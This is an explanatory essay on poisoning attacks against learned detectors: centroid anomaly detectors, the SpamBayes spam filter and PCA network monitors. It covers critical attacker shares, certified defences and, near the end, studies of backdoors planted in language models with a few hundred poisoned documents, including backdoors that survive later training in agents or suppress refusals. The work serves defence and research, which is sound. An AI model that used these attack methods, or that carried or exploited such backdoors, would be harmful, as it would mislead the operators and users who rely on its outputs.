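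Even small fluctuations in the centre's position could matter, because the nearest of the 20 exploits in the earlier tests lay 0.058 radii outside the boundary, only 0.005 beyond the limit for an attacker supplying 5% of the traffic. An attacker who can see the detector's state could hold the centre near its limit and send the exploit when a fluctuation carries the centre far enough. Kloft and Laskov write that an attack on a target beyond the limit fails even with infinite effort, but this is strictly true only of the centre's average position.

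### The critical share

Solving D = ν/(1 − ν) for ν gives the share of traffic the attacker needs to reach a given target:

ν = D/(1 + D).

The ratio ν/(1 − ν) is also the number of attack points per honest point. To hold the centre D radii from its starting position, the attacker must send D points for every honest one. The nearest exploit requires 58 attack requests per 1,000 honest ones, or 5.5% of all traffic. The farthest, at 0.179 radii, requires 179 per 1,000, or 15.2%. A target one radius away requires half of all traffic, and one at three radii requires three quarters.

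At exactly the critical share, the expected displacement approaches the target but never reaches it. With a larger share, the attack finishes sooner and needs fewer attack points. For D = 0.179 and a window of 1,000, the formula for E(D) gives the following figures.

| Attack share | Limit on D | Total points needed | Attack points among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.176 | out of reach | out of reach |
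| 16% | 0.190 | 3,343 | 535 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 1,573 | 315 |
| 30% | 0.429 | 772 | 232 |
| 50% | 1 | 394 | 197 |
| 100% | none | 179 | 179 |

If the attacker's share of the traffic is below the critical share, the attack fails on average, however many points the attacker sends. Above the critical share, the number of points needed is proportional to the window size, as it was when the attacker supplied all the traffic. A larger window makes the attack take longer but does not change the critical share.

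This protects busy sites more than quiet ones. With a million honest requests a day, even the nearest exploit requires more than 58,000 attack requests a day. Kloft and Laskov argue that generating that much traffic to a highly visible site could be prohibitively expensive. A site with 1,000 honest requests a day gets no such benefit, since 59 attack requests a day are enough.

### The resemblance to the ceiling on malicious noise

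The critical share D/(1 + D) has the same form as Kearns and Li's upper limit ε/(1 + ε) because each marks the point where the attacker's influence equals that of the honest data. In Kearns and Li's proof, the adversary succeeds when false examples of a rare point are as common as honest ones, so η = (1 − η)ε. The detector's centre stops moving when the attacker's push equals the pull of the honest traffic, so ν = (1 − ν)D. If the attacker supplies 5% of the data, a fixed rule cannot guarantee an error below 5.3%, and the attacker can hold the detector's centre 0.053 radii from its starting position.

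However, ε is a probability, while D is a distance that can exceed one. A small ε is a strict accuracy requirement for the learner, whereas a small D means the attacker has chosen an easy target.

The ceiling holds for every learner, because at that noise rate the data look the same whichever rule is true, but the critical share describes one detector, which takes the mean of all points within a radius r of its centre. Without the radius limit, a single point far enough away could move the mean any distance. A detector that estimated its centre differently, for instance with a median, could have a different critical share.

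### When honest points start to fall outside

A real detector also rejects honest points outside its sphere. As the centre moves, the honest points farthest behind it tend to be rejected first, and these would have pulled it back the most. The attack can therefore speed up as it proceeds.

These rejections are also false alarms, which warn the operator. In Kloft and Laskov's second model, if the detector rejects more than a fraction α of honest points, the attack has failed and the detector returns to a safe state. In their 2010 preprint, the detector also stops updating for a while. The formal model in the 2012 version only restores the original centre, but Kloft and Laskov still recommend turning off updates in practice.

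An attack that stays within the limit can still make the detector reject a fraction α of the honest points, which helps the attacker in two ways. The pull of honest traffic towards the original centre weakens by up to a fraction α. The accepted honest points also no longer balance around the original centre, because the missing ones may have been up to a full radius behind it. This adds a forward push of up to α for each honest point. The balance becomes

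ν + α(1 − ν) = (1 − ν)(1 − α)D,

so the expected displacement is at most

(ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

The bound can be written as ν′/(1 − ν′), where ν′ = ν + α(1 − ν), because 1 − ν′ = (1 − ν)(1 − α). At worst, tolerating a false alarm rate of α is like letting the attacker control a fraction α of the honest traffic.

With ν = 0.05 and α = 0.005, ν′ is 0.05475 and the limit rises from 0.053 to 0.058. The share the attacker provably needs falls from 5.5% to 5.0% for the nearest exploit and from 15.2% to 14.8% for the farthest. A looser alarm would help the attacker more, since α = 0.05 would raise the limit to 0.108, about twice the original.

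The proof assumes that honest points are spread symmetrically along the attack direction, so restoring the centre does not itself help the attacker. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that some kernels break this symmetry.

### Tests on web requests

Kloft and Laskov calculated the critical shares for the 20 real exploits by applying D/(1 + D) to the distances they had measured, with the detector's radius set for a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The results ranged from 5.5%, for an attack on the ALT-N WebAdmin program, to 15.2%, for an attack on Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server through its WebDAV feature. Fifteen of the 20 were above 13%. The text of both the preprint and the journal version gives the range as 5 to 20 percent, but the highest value in the tables of both is 15.2%.

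Those shares come from calculations, so Kloft and Laskov also simulated attacks. To choose a sensible value for α, they first mixed poisoned points aimed at the WebDAV exploit into normal requests at various attack shares, and recorded the highest false alarm rate over 10,000 steps and ten runs. They concluded that a limit of 0.5% would not disrupt normal operation.

They then ran attacks on the two extreme exploits against the detector that removes the mean.

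| Exploit | Predicted critical share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The attacks ran for up to ten windows' worth of points, long enough for the displacement to level off. Each prediction fell between a traffic share at which the attack failed and one at which it succeeded, and the two shares were less than 2.5 percentage points apart. This is good agreement for such a simple formula.

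All the normal requests came from a random sample of ten days of traffic. In the test that set α, the researchers drew them repeatedly from a pool of 500. Random sampling removes any trend over time, so the honest mean stayed fixed. The simulations support the formula under that condition but can't show whether live traffic meets it.

### Traffic that drifts

Detectors use a window because traffic changes, so the assumption of a fixed honest mean conflicts with the reason for having one. Suppose the mean of honest traffic has moved m radii towards the target. Honest points then pull the centre towards this new position, and the limit becomes

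m + ν/(1 − ν).

If m = 0.1 and the attacker supplies 5% of the traffic, the centre ends up 0.153 radii from its original position instead of 0.053. The critical share for the farthest exploit falls from 15.2% to 7.3%. Drift in the opposite direction protects the detector, but an attacker who monitors the traffic can wait for a favourable change.

The attacker's share can also vary. Suppose an attacker sends requests at a steady rate and supplies 5% of the traffic by day. If honest traffic falls to a tenth of its daytime level at night, the same requests make up about 34% of the total. The limit then rises to 0.53, and a window of 1,000 is small enough for the attacker to reach the farthest exploit within about 635 requests.

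An attacker whose long-run share is limited can still produce such bursts. *Robust Online and Distributed Mean Estimation Under Adversarial Data Corruption* (2022) lets an adversary replace a fraction η of all the samples received so far, with η below 1/16. At η = 0.05, an adversary who left the first million samples alone could corrupt the next 52,000 in a row. That may be tolerable for an estimate based on the whole history, but it would fill a window of 1,000 samples 52 times over. The detector's guarantee holds only if honest traffic keeps arriving throughout the attack.

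### Measuring the false alarm rate

The safeguard requires an estimate of the rate at which the detector rejects honest points. Kloft and Laskov used a separate set of 500 clean requests, in which a rate of 0.5% corresponds to two or three rejections. If the true rate were 0.5%, more than half of such sets would contain two rejections or fewer. For live use, they suggest caching incoming data, for example for 24 hours, and training on it only once there is enough for a confident estimate. With 10,000 honest requests, rates of 0.1% and 0.5% would produce about 10 and 50 rejections, which are easy to tell apart.

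Cached traffic also has no labels showing which requests are honest. The attacker's poisoned points lie inside the sphere, so the detector accepts them, which lowers the measured false alarm rate. If the attacker supplies 15% of the traffic, a true rate of 0.5% would be measured as 0.43%. Rejected points may also be real intrusions, so someone has to inspect the alarms to know how many are false.

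The attacker can use this uncertainty to trigger the safeguard. If the operator counts every rejection as a false alarm, junk requests amounting to 0.4% of the traffic are enough to raise the apparent false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. That is far less than the 5.5% needed to get the nearest exploit accepted. Kloft and Laskov exclude attacks that flood a detector with junk from their analysis.

Each shutdown sets back the detector's adaptation to legitimate change. If honest traffic has moved since the safe state was saved, restoring that state may cause more false alarms and trigger the safeguard again. Legitimate drift could also trigger the safeguard without an attacker, because a large enough change puts honest points outside the old sphere.

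Drift detectors do not necessarily detect poisoning either. *Online AutoML* (2026) compared a standard drift detector's alarms with the positions of poisoned samples in traffic from connected devices. When the attack flipped labels, no alarm coincided with a poisoned sample. When the attack added noise, a few alarms did, including one of 24 in one test. Attackers can also target drift detectors, and Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors used alongside them.

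### Poisoning that looks like legitimate change

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) analyse a similar problem for models that learn from a sequence of datasets, or tasks. At each task, the model fits the new data but pays a penalty for moving away from its previous state. They prove that if an adversary can shift the data in a constant share of the tasks, there are cases where no choice of penalty guarantees that the model converges to the best model. This holds even if the honest data always follow the same distribution and each shift is limited in size. The model can't distinguish malicious shifts from legitimate ones, so a penalty strong enough to block malicious shifts also blocks legitimate ones.

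The centroid detector also fails to converge. When the attacker supplies 5% of the traffic, the centroid's expected displacement approaches 0.053 radii, and more data does not remove it. Kloft and Laskov's bound limits this error, and that may be enough if the attacker's targets are farther away.

Hu and Duan also designed a defence that restores an earlier state. It compares the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of older tasks. If the result is unusually large, the defence discards both updates, because the comparison doesn't show which of the two tasks was poisoned. They prove that in linear regression, with a fixed number K of poisoned tasks among T, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to K²/T. In image classification tests with 10 poisoned tasks out of 100, the defence detected every attack, while accuracy alone gave no clear sign of the poisoning.

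The defence fails when attacks are frequent, because if nearly every task is poisoned, it discards nearly everything and the model stops learning. For frequent attacks that add noise of limited size without shifting the average, Hu and Duan instead adjust the penalty to make the model less sensitive to the directions an attacker would exploit. The model then learns more slowly but still converges.

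### Certificates for attackers who adapt

Kloft and Laskov worked out the best attack on one detector. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method for bounding the damage to any learner that updates after each point. As in the earlier model, each point has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, who can choose it based on the learner's entire history. Most earlier certificates, including those in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), cover an attacker who alters a fixed training set before learning begins.

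The method assigns a bounded score to every possible state of the learner. Suppose that in every state, whatever the attacker sends, the current damage plus the expected change in the score is at most C. Because the score is bounded, its average change per step approaches zero over a long attack, so the average damage is also at most C. Any score that meets this condition gives a valid upper bound on the average damage, and a better-chosen score gives a tighter one.

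Kloft and Laskov's limit follows from a simple choice of score. Let the damage be the displacement D, and let the score be nD/(1 − ν). The expected change in D is at most (ν − (1 − ν)D)/n, so the expected change in the score is at most

ν/(1 − ν) − D.

Adding the damage D leaves ν/(1 − ν), whatever the current state.

To estimate a mean, Bose and colleagues use the same update as the detector that removes its mean, with a learning rate of 1/n. They measure damage by the squared distance between the estimate and the true mean, averaged over time, so their certificate also includes random fluctuations. Standard software can find the best score of a quadratic form by solving a convex optimization problem.

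The detector accepts points inside a sphere that moves with its centre. A filter that only accepts points within a fixed distance of the true mean is harder to exploit, but it can't adapt if that mean changes. If the fixed distance equals the sphere's radius, the attacker can hold the expected centre only ν radii from the true mean, where ν is the attacker's share of the traffic, because each attack point moves the centre less as the centre nears the edge of the permitted region. At ν = 0.05 the limit is 0.05 radii, compared with 0.053 for the moving sphere, and at ν = 0.5 it is half a radius instead of a full one.

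Bose and colleagues also derived certificates for linear classifiers and tested them on pairs of image classes, using three kinds of attack and poisoning between 1% and 5% of the training points. The damage was always below the certified limit. In another test, they used a linear model trained on human ratings to predict how helpful or correct a language model's answers were. The certificates identified learning rates and penalties that left this model vulnerable. A designer can therefore use them to choose settings that balance ordinary accuracy against robustness.

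The method covers many more kinds of learner and damage than Kloft and Laskov's analysis, but it keeps two of their main assumptions, that the attacker's share of the data is constant and that the honest points come from a fixed distribution. Computing a certificate also requires knowing that distribution, so Bose and colleagues choose the settings using other datasets that they expect to be similar.

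A different guarantee limits the chance that poisoning changes the final model at all. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) gives one for language models that learn from users' preferences over several rounds. With the method's other settings fixed, the number of preferences an attacker must control in each round grows with the square root of the number of users. With a hundred times as many users, the attacker must therefore control ten times as many preferences, which is a tenth of the share needed before.

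### Limits on time and on sources

A limit on the attacker's share is hard to enforce when one person can pose as many users. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) limits the attack's duration instead. Its method trains a new model on recent data in each period and takes a vote among the latest models. This requires reliable records of when each example arrived.

Suppose 25 monthly models, each trained on three months of data, vote on a request, and without poisoning all of them would classify it as an intrusion. A six-month attack can affect at most eight models, however many points it poisons, so the vote is still at least 17 to 8. The guarantee covers attacks of up to ten months, but a longer one can change the result. Voting also slows adaptation, because a majority of the models must learn a legitimate change before the vote reflects it.

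A learner that knows the source of each reading can also distinguish drift from poisoning by comparing sources. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) considers sensors that all measure the same changing process. A small fraction of them may be malicious throughout, and the learner must commit to an estimate at every step. A real change should affect most of the sensors, whereas the malicious ones can alter only their own readings. Under a standard condition on the honest data, committing at every step instead of waiting until the end increases the total error over T steps by a factor that grows only with log T. This approach requires sources that an attacker can't multiply, so it doesn't suit anonymous web requests.

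## What the bounds implied for detectors in use

Kloft and Laskov wrote that the PAC results on corrupted data were "not connected to modern learning algorithms". The one-class theorem of Kearns and Li agrees with the centroid analysis when both describe the same traffic, although the limits they give for a detector like Kloft and Laskov's seem to support that claim. The theorem puts the tolerable corruption below 0.04% of the training data, while the centroid analysis gives critical shares of 5.5% and above. Neither result is a safe guide to other learned detectors. One spam filter became unusable when an attacker supplied 1% of its training messages.

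### The one-class bound applied to a centroid detector

In their tests on web requests, Kloft and Laskov reduced each request to 256 numbers, and their detector accepted everything inside a ball. A regular simplex, the counterpart of an equilateral triangle, has 257 corners in 256 dimensions. For each corner, some ball contains the simplex's centre and all the other corners but excludes that one, so Kearns and Li's theorem applies with t = 257. At ε = 0.1, a learner that trains only on normal traffic can tolerate malicious noise only at rates below 0.1/256, or about 0.039%.

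That figure requires δ to be below 1/257. At δ = 0.05 the limit is 0.56%, as in the factory example, and is still a tenth of the lowest critical share. But ε = 0.1 lets the detector reject almost 10% of normal requests. An operator who accepts false alarms on only 0.1% of requests needs ε = 0.001, which lowers the limit to 0.0004%.

To compare the two analyses, suppose that 90% of normal requests lie at the centre of the simplex, the other 10% are spread evenly over 256 of its corners, and the intrusion lies at the remaining corner. The mean of the normal requests is then off centre, away from the intrusion, by 0.1/256 of the distance from the centre to a corner. A detector centred on this mean, with a radius equal to the full distance from the centre to a corner, accepts all the normal requests and rejects the intrusion, which lies D = 0.00039 radii outside the boundary. Kloft and Laskov's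 formula D/(1 + D) gives a critical share of 0.039%, which is exactly the rate at which Kearns and Li's adversary makes all 257 corners look alike.

The gap between 0.039% and 5.5% comes from where the intrusion lies. Kearns and Li let the adversary choose the worst possible distribution, which puts the intrusion almost on the boundary. The 20 exploits that Kloft and Laskov measured lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, about 150 to 460 times as far from it as the worst-case intrusion.

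The formula D/(1 + D) depends on a fixed radius and on honest points staying within one radius of an unchanging mean. The PAC model imposes neither condition, so Kloft and Laskov were right that the worst-case theorem is a poor estimate for their detector. The theorem is still a useful warning about traffic in which harmful requests closely resemble rare but legitimate ones.

### A spam filter that failed at one percent

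SpamBayes is a spam filter that scores each word based on how often the word appears in the spam and in the legitimate messages it has trained on. It combines the scores of the words in a new message to classify it as spam, legitimate or "unsure". In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues studied what an attacker could do by sending messages that the filter would later train on. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) reviews that study.

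The attack messages contained a very large vocabulary of ordinary words and counted as spam in training, so the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. Suppose a word appears in 10 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages. If 101 attack messages containing the word are added, it appears in about 2% of the spam and 0.2% of the legitimate mail. Leaving aside the filter's smoothing, the word's spam score rises from 0 to about 0.91. Huang and colleagues explain that rare words are the most vulnerable because the filter has little other evidence about them.

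The researchers trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tried word lists from a spelling dictionary and from Usenet discussion groups. Nelson reports in the 2010 dissertation that every version of the attack made the filter unusable when the attacker controlled as little as 1% of the training set, or 101 messages. Nelson also reproduces real emails that resemble such attacks. Another attack aimed to block one particular legitimate message. Over 200 trials, it was also highly effective when the attacker controlled a small share of the training set, although the attacker had only a 50% chance of guessing each word in the target message.

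The ceiling on malicious noise implies that, at 1% noise, no fixed rule can guarantee an error below about 1%. This limit applies even to the best possible learner, so SpamBayes could have a higher error, and the ceiling does not rule out a better filter.

The attack on SpamBayes violated the centroid analysis's assumption that each training point has limited influence. A point inside the sphere moves the mean by at most r/n, whereas a single email can change the scores of tens of thousands of words. The attacker also didn't have to imitate normal data, because SpamBayes trains on spam as well, and the messages harmed the filter without reaching the inbox. Checking the labels would not have helped, because the messages really were spam.

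### Gradual poisoning of a network monitor

Some network operators look for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, by measuring the volume on every link. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together. A detector based on principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which the measurements vary most and treats variation along them as normal. It raises an alarm when a measurement deviates too much in other directions.

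In 2009 Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues studied an attacker who adds extra traffic, or "chaff", along one route while a PCA-based detector is training. The chaff makes the route's volume vary more, so the detector learns that variation as normal and a later flood along the same route stands out less. Nelson's dissertation, which covers the same work, describes tests of all 144 possible target flows using data from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 nodes and 15 links. With 10% chaff, the detector became much worse at separating floods from ordinary traffic.

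PCA is sensitive to distant points added to its training data because a point's effect on the variance grows with the square of its distance from the mean. If 1,000 measurements along some direction have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adding ten more at a value of 10, about 1% of the data, shifts the mean by only 0.1 but nearly doubles the variance.

A sudden increase in chaff may look abnormal, so the researchers also simulated poisoning that started small and grew every week as the detector retrained. They named it after the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. They tested weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%, which double the chaff in about 70, 35, 14 and 5 weeks. At 5% and 15%, the detector missed significantly more floods within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

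The centroid analysis assumes that the accepted region has a fixed shape, so it does not cover this attack. The centroid detector learns only where normal traffic is centred, while the PCA detector also learns which directions count as normal, so poisoning can change the region's shape. The gradual version of the attack also violates the assumption of a constant attack share, which the limit on the centre's displacement depends on.

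The researchers' remedy, Antidote, combines a version of PCA that is less sensitive to extreme values with a different alarm threshold. Nelson found that it performed about as well as the original on clean data and lost only a little accuracy at 10% chaff. Changing the algorithm helped without any new limit on the attacker.

### What a designer can use

The critical shares suggest capping how much of the training data any one source can supply. The cap also has to apply to any group of sources that might be working together, because six accounts capped at 1% each can together supply 6%, more than the nearest exploit requires. The SpamBayes result shows that a cap of a few percent gives little protection if one example can change most of the model. A designer has to limit the influence of each example too, as the centroid detector does with its radius and smooth boosting does with its cap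 on weights.

A second precaution is to test each update for false alarms before deploying it. This would probably have exposed the SpamBayes attack, whose main effect was to misfile legitimate mail. Nelson's dissertation includes a defence of this kind, Reject On Negative Impact, which leaves out training messages that make the filter's predictions worse. The test is much less useful against the attack on the PCA detector, which makes the detector miss floods and need not cause false alarms. Kloft and Laskov's simulations showed that it also doesn't stop an attacker of the centroid detector who controls more than the critical share of the traffic. An operator could also test updates on stored examples of known intrusions, but that reveals only poisoning meant to hide similar intrusions.

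Longer windows give the operator more time to notice an attack. If a site receives 10,000 requests a day and an attacker supplies 20% of them, the formula for the centre's expected displacement implies that the attacker would need under four hours to get the farthest of the 20 exploits accepted with a window of 1,000, and about 16 days with a window of 100,000. However, the detector with the longer window also needs about a week, instead of 100 minutes, to move halfway to a new pattern of legitimate traffic. The attacker eventually succeeds in either case, so delaying the attack is useful only if somebody investigates in the meantime.

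The theory's advice to learn from both positive and negative examples is harder to apply. At ε = 0.1, Kearns and Li's ceiling for learners with both is 9.1%, more than 200 times the 0.039% limit for learning balls from positive examples alone. SpamBayes had both and still failed with 1% of its training data poisoned, so negative examples make robust learning possible but don't ensure it. The 9.1% ceiling also assumes that the negative examples come from the same distribution as the intrusions the detector will face. Operators use anomaly detectors largely to catch new intrusions, for which they have no examples, though past attacks may still help with variants of known exploits.

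### Bounds for one dataset at a time

A worst-case theorem can be far too pessimistic about a particular dataset, and a detector that survives a few known attacks may still fail against a new one. To avoid both problems, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, developed a method that computes, for a given dataset and defence, an approximate limit on the damage from any attack, known or unknown.

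The defender first removes outliers and then fits a linear classifier by minimizing the hinge loss, a penalty that is at least 1 for every misclassified example. The attacker knows the clean data and the algorithm, and adds ηn poisoned points to n clean ones. For any fixed classifier θ, let

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + η × (largest loss of θ on any point the filter accepts).

The total loss of θ on clean and poisoned data, divided by n, is at most U(θ) however the attacker chooses the points. The defender picks the classifier with the lowest total loss, so that classifier's total can't exceed the total for θ. Its loss on the clean data alone can't exceed its total, since losses are never negative. For every θ, U(θ) is therefore an upper limit on the chosen classifier's clean loss divided by n, and the method searches for the θ that gives the lowest limit.

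For example, suppose a classifier has an average clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 2 on any point that passes the filter. With 3% poison, U is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11, so the poisoned classifier misclassifies at most 11% of the clean examples. If points with a loss of 20 could pass the filter, the limit would be 65%.

The search also produces a candidate attack, which shows how much damage an attacker can do. When the attack does nearly as much damage as the limit allows, both figures must be close to the true worst case. Applying the limit to new data assumes that the dataset is large enough for training and test losses to be close, and that the filter does not discard clean examples that matter.

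Steinhardt and colleagues began with a filter that knows the true centre of each class and removes points too far from it. On two image datasets, handwritten ones and sevens (MNIST-1-7) and photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish), none of their attacks pushed the error above 4%, even with 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones. The computed limits on the error were 7% and 10%. On a set of film reviews from IMDB, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews have many features, most of them irrelevant, which gives an attacker more ways to build damaging points that pass the filter.

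Some of these results are below the error given by the worst-case theory, and others are above it. Adding 30 points per 100 corresponds to a malicious noise rate of 23%, at which Kearns and Li's adversary can force an error of 30% on the worst distribution. The image datasets are much easier to defend than that worst case. For the film reviews, the same argument guarantees only that the adversary can force an error of 3%, but the attack raised this classifier's error by 11 percentage points.

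In practice, a filter must estimate the true centres from data that may be poisoned. When the filter did this, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the image datasets at up to 5% poison. At 30%, the attacker could move the estimated centres and then insert more harmful points, which raised the error on the handwritten digits to 40%. The centroid detector has the same weakness.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reported attacks that get past filters of this general kind. Much of the later work on certificates, including *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, relies on voting, which does not need Steinhardt and colleagues' two assumptions. A voting certificate gives the number of changed training points that a prediction can tolerate, while the 2017 method bounds the average error for a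 given fraction of poison.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Whether a poisoning limit is stated as a number of examples or as a fraction of the training set matters most for language models, because their training sets are enormous. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents in models of every size they tested, and they found the same pattern in other experiments. When they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into an assistant, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

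This does not contradict a theory in which the damage depends on the fraction of corrupted data, because PAC learning measures error on honest data, where the trigger practically never appears. By Kearns and Li's argument, poisoning at the largest model's rate, 0.00016%, forces an error of only about the same size on a fixed rule. A model can produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears and still have almost no additional error on ordinary text. The attacker, or someone else, has to supply the trigger again when the model is in use, and the PAC definition does not count mistakes on such inputs.

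The same theory may explain why the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs barely grows with the dataset. In the proof of the limit on tolerable noise, the adversary has to match the honest evidence about a rare point, and that evidence grows in proportion to the sample. If honest text never contains the trigger, the attacker has no honest evidence to match and needs only enough examples for the model to learn the association.

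If the trigger were common in honest text, the attacker would probably need more poisoned documents for a larger model, as the ceiling's proof suggests. The smallest model's training text would fill about 7 million documents as long as the poisoned ones, and the largest model's would fill about 155 million. A phrase that occurs in one honest document in 10,000 would therefore appear in about 700 documents in the smaller set and 15,500 in the larger one.

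Average quality does seem to depend on the fraction. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with various shares η of corrupted text and compared them with clean models of the same design. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. On clean text, poisoning increased perplexity by a proportion that roughly followed a power law,

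Δ ≈ Cη^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

Surprisingly, the exponent a was not a whole number. In a smooth model, a small share of poison η moves the parameters by an amount proportional to η. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises in proportion to η², and a tenfold cut in poison reduces the damage a hundredfold. Halder and colleagues show that other exponents can arise when much of the useful information lies in rare, extreme examples. Limiting the influence of these examples loses some of that information, while a looser limit lets in more poison. In one version of their simplified model, the exponent is 2/3 if the data and the number of parameters grow together and 3/2 if data are plentiful, so a tenfold cut in poison reduces the damage by a factor of about 5 or 32, respectively. Their link between this model and real language models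 is a hypothesis.

Other studies from 2026 suggest that 250 is not a universal threshold. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found in 161 fine-tuning runs that whether a hidden behaviour took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, but the behaviour never took hold with fewer than 750.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted early survives the later stages of training in models that act as agents and carry out commands. Souly and colleagues had not tested whether backdoors persist in this way. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text of a model with 4 billion parameters and used clean data afterwards. In 32 attempts at each test prompt, the model showed the planted behaviour at least once on 93% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10% with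 another. The attack succeeded more often in larger models.

In a single series of runs with the less effective trigger, the rate fell from 20% of prompts at 0.1% poison to 1.4% at 0.0005%. Even 0.0005% amounted to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Hu and colleagues kept the training set the same size, so the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, and the results can't show which mattered.

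Model size doesn't have a consistent effect either. *ToxScreen* (2026) compared several kinds of backdoor in models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Backdoors that caused misclassification worked almost every time in the models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% of the time in one model with 8 billion. That same model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that stopped it from refusing harmful requests.
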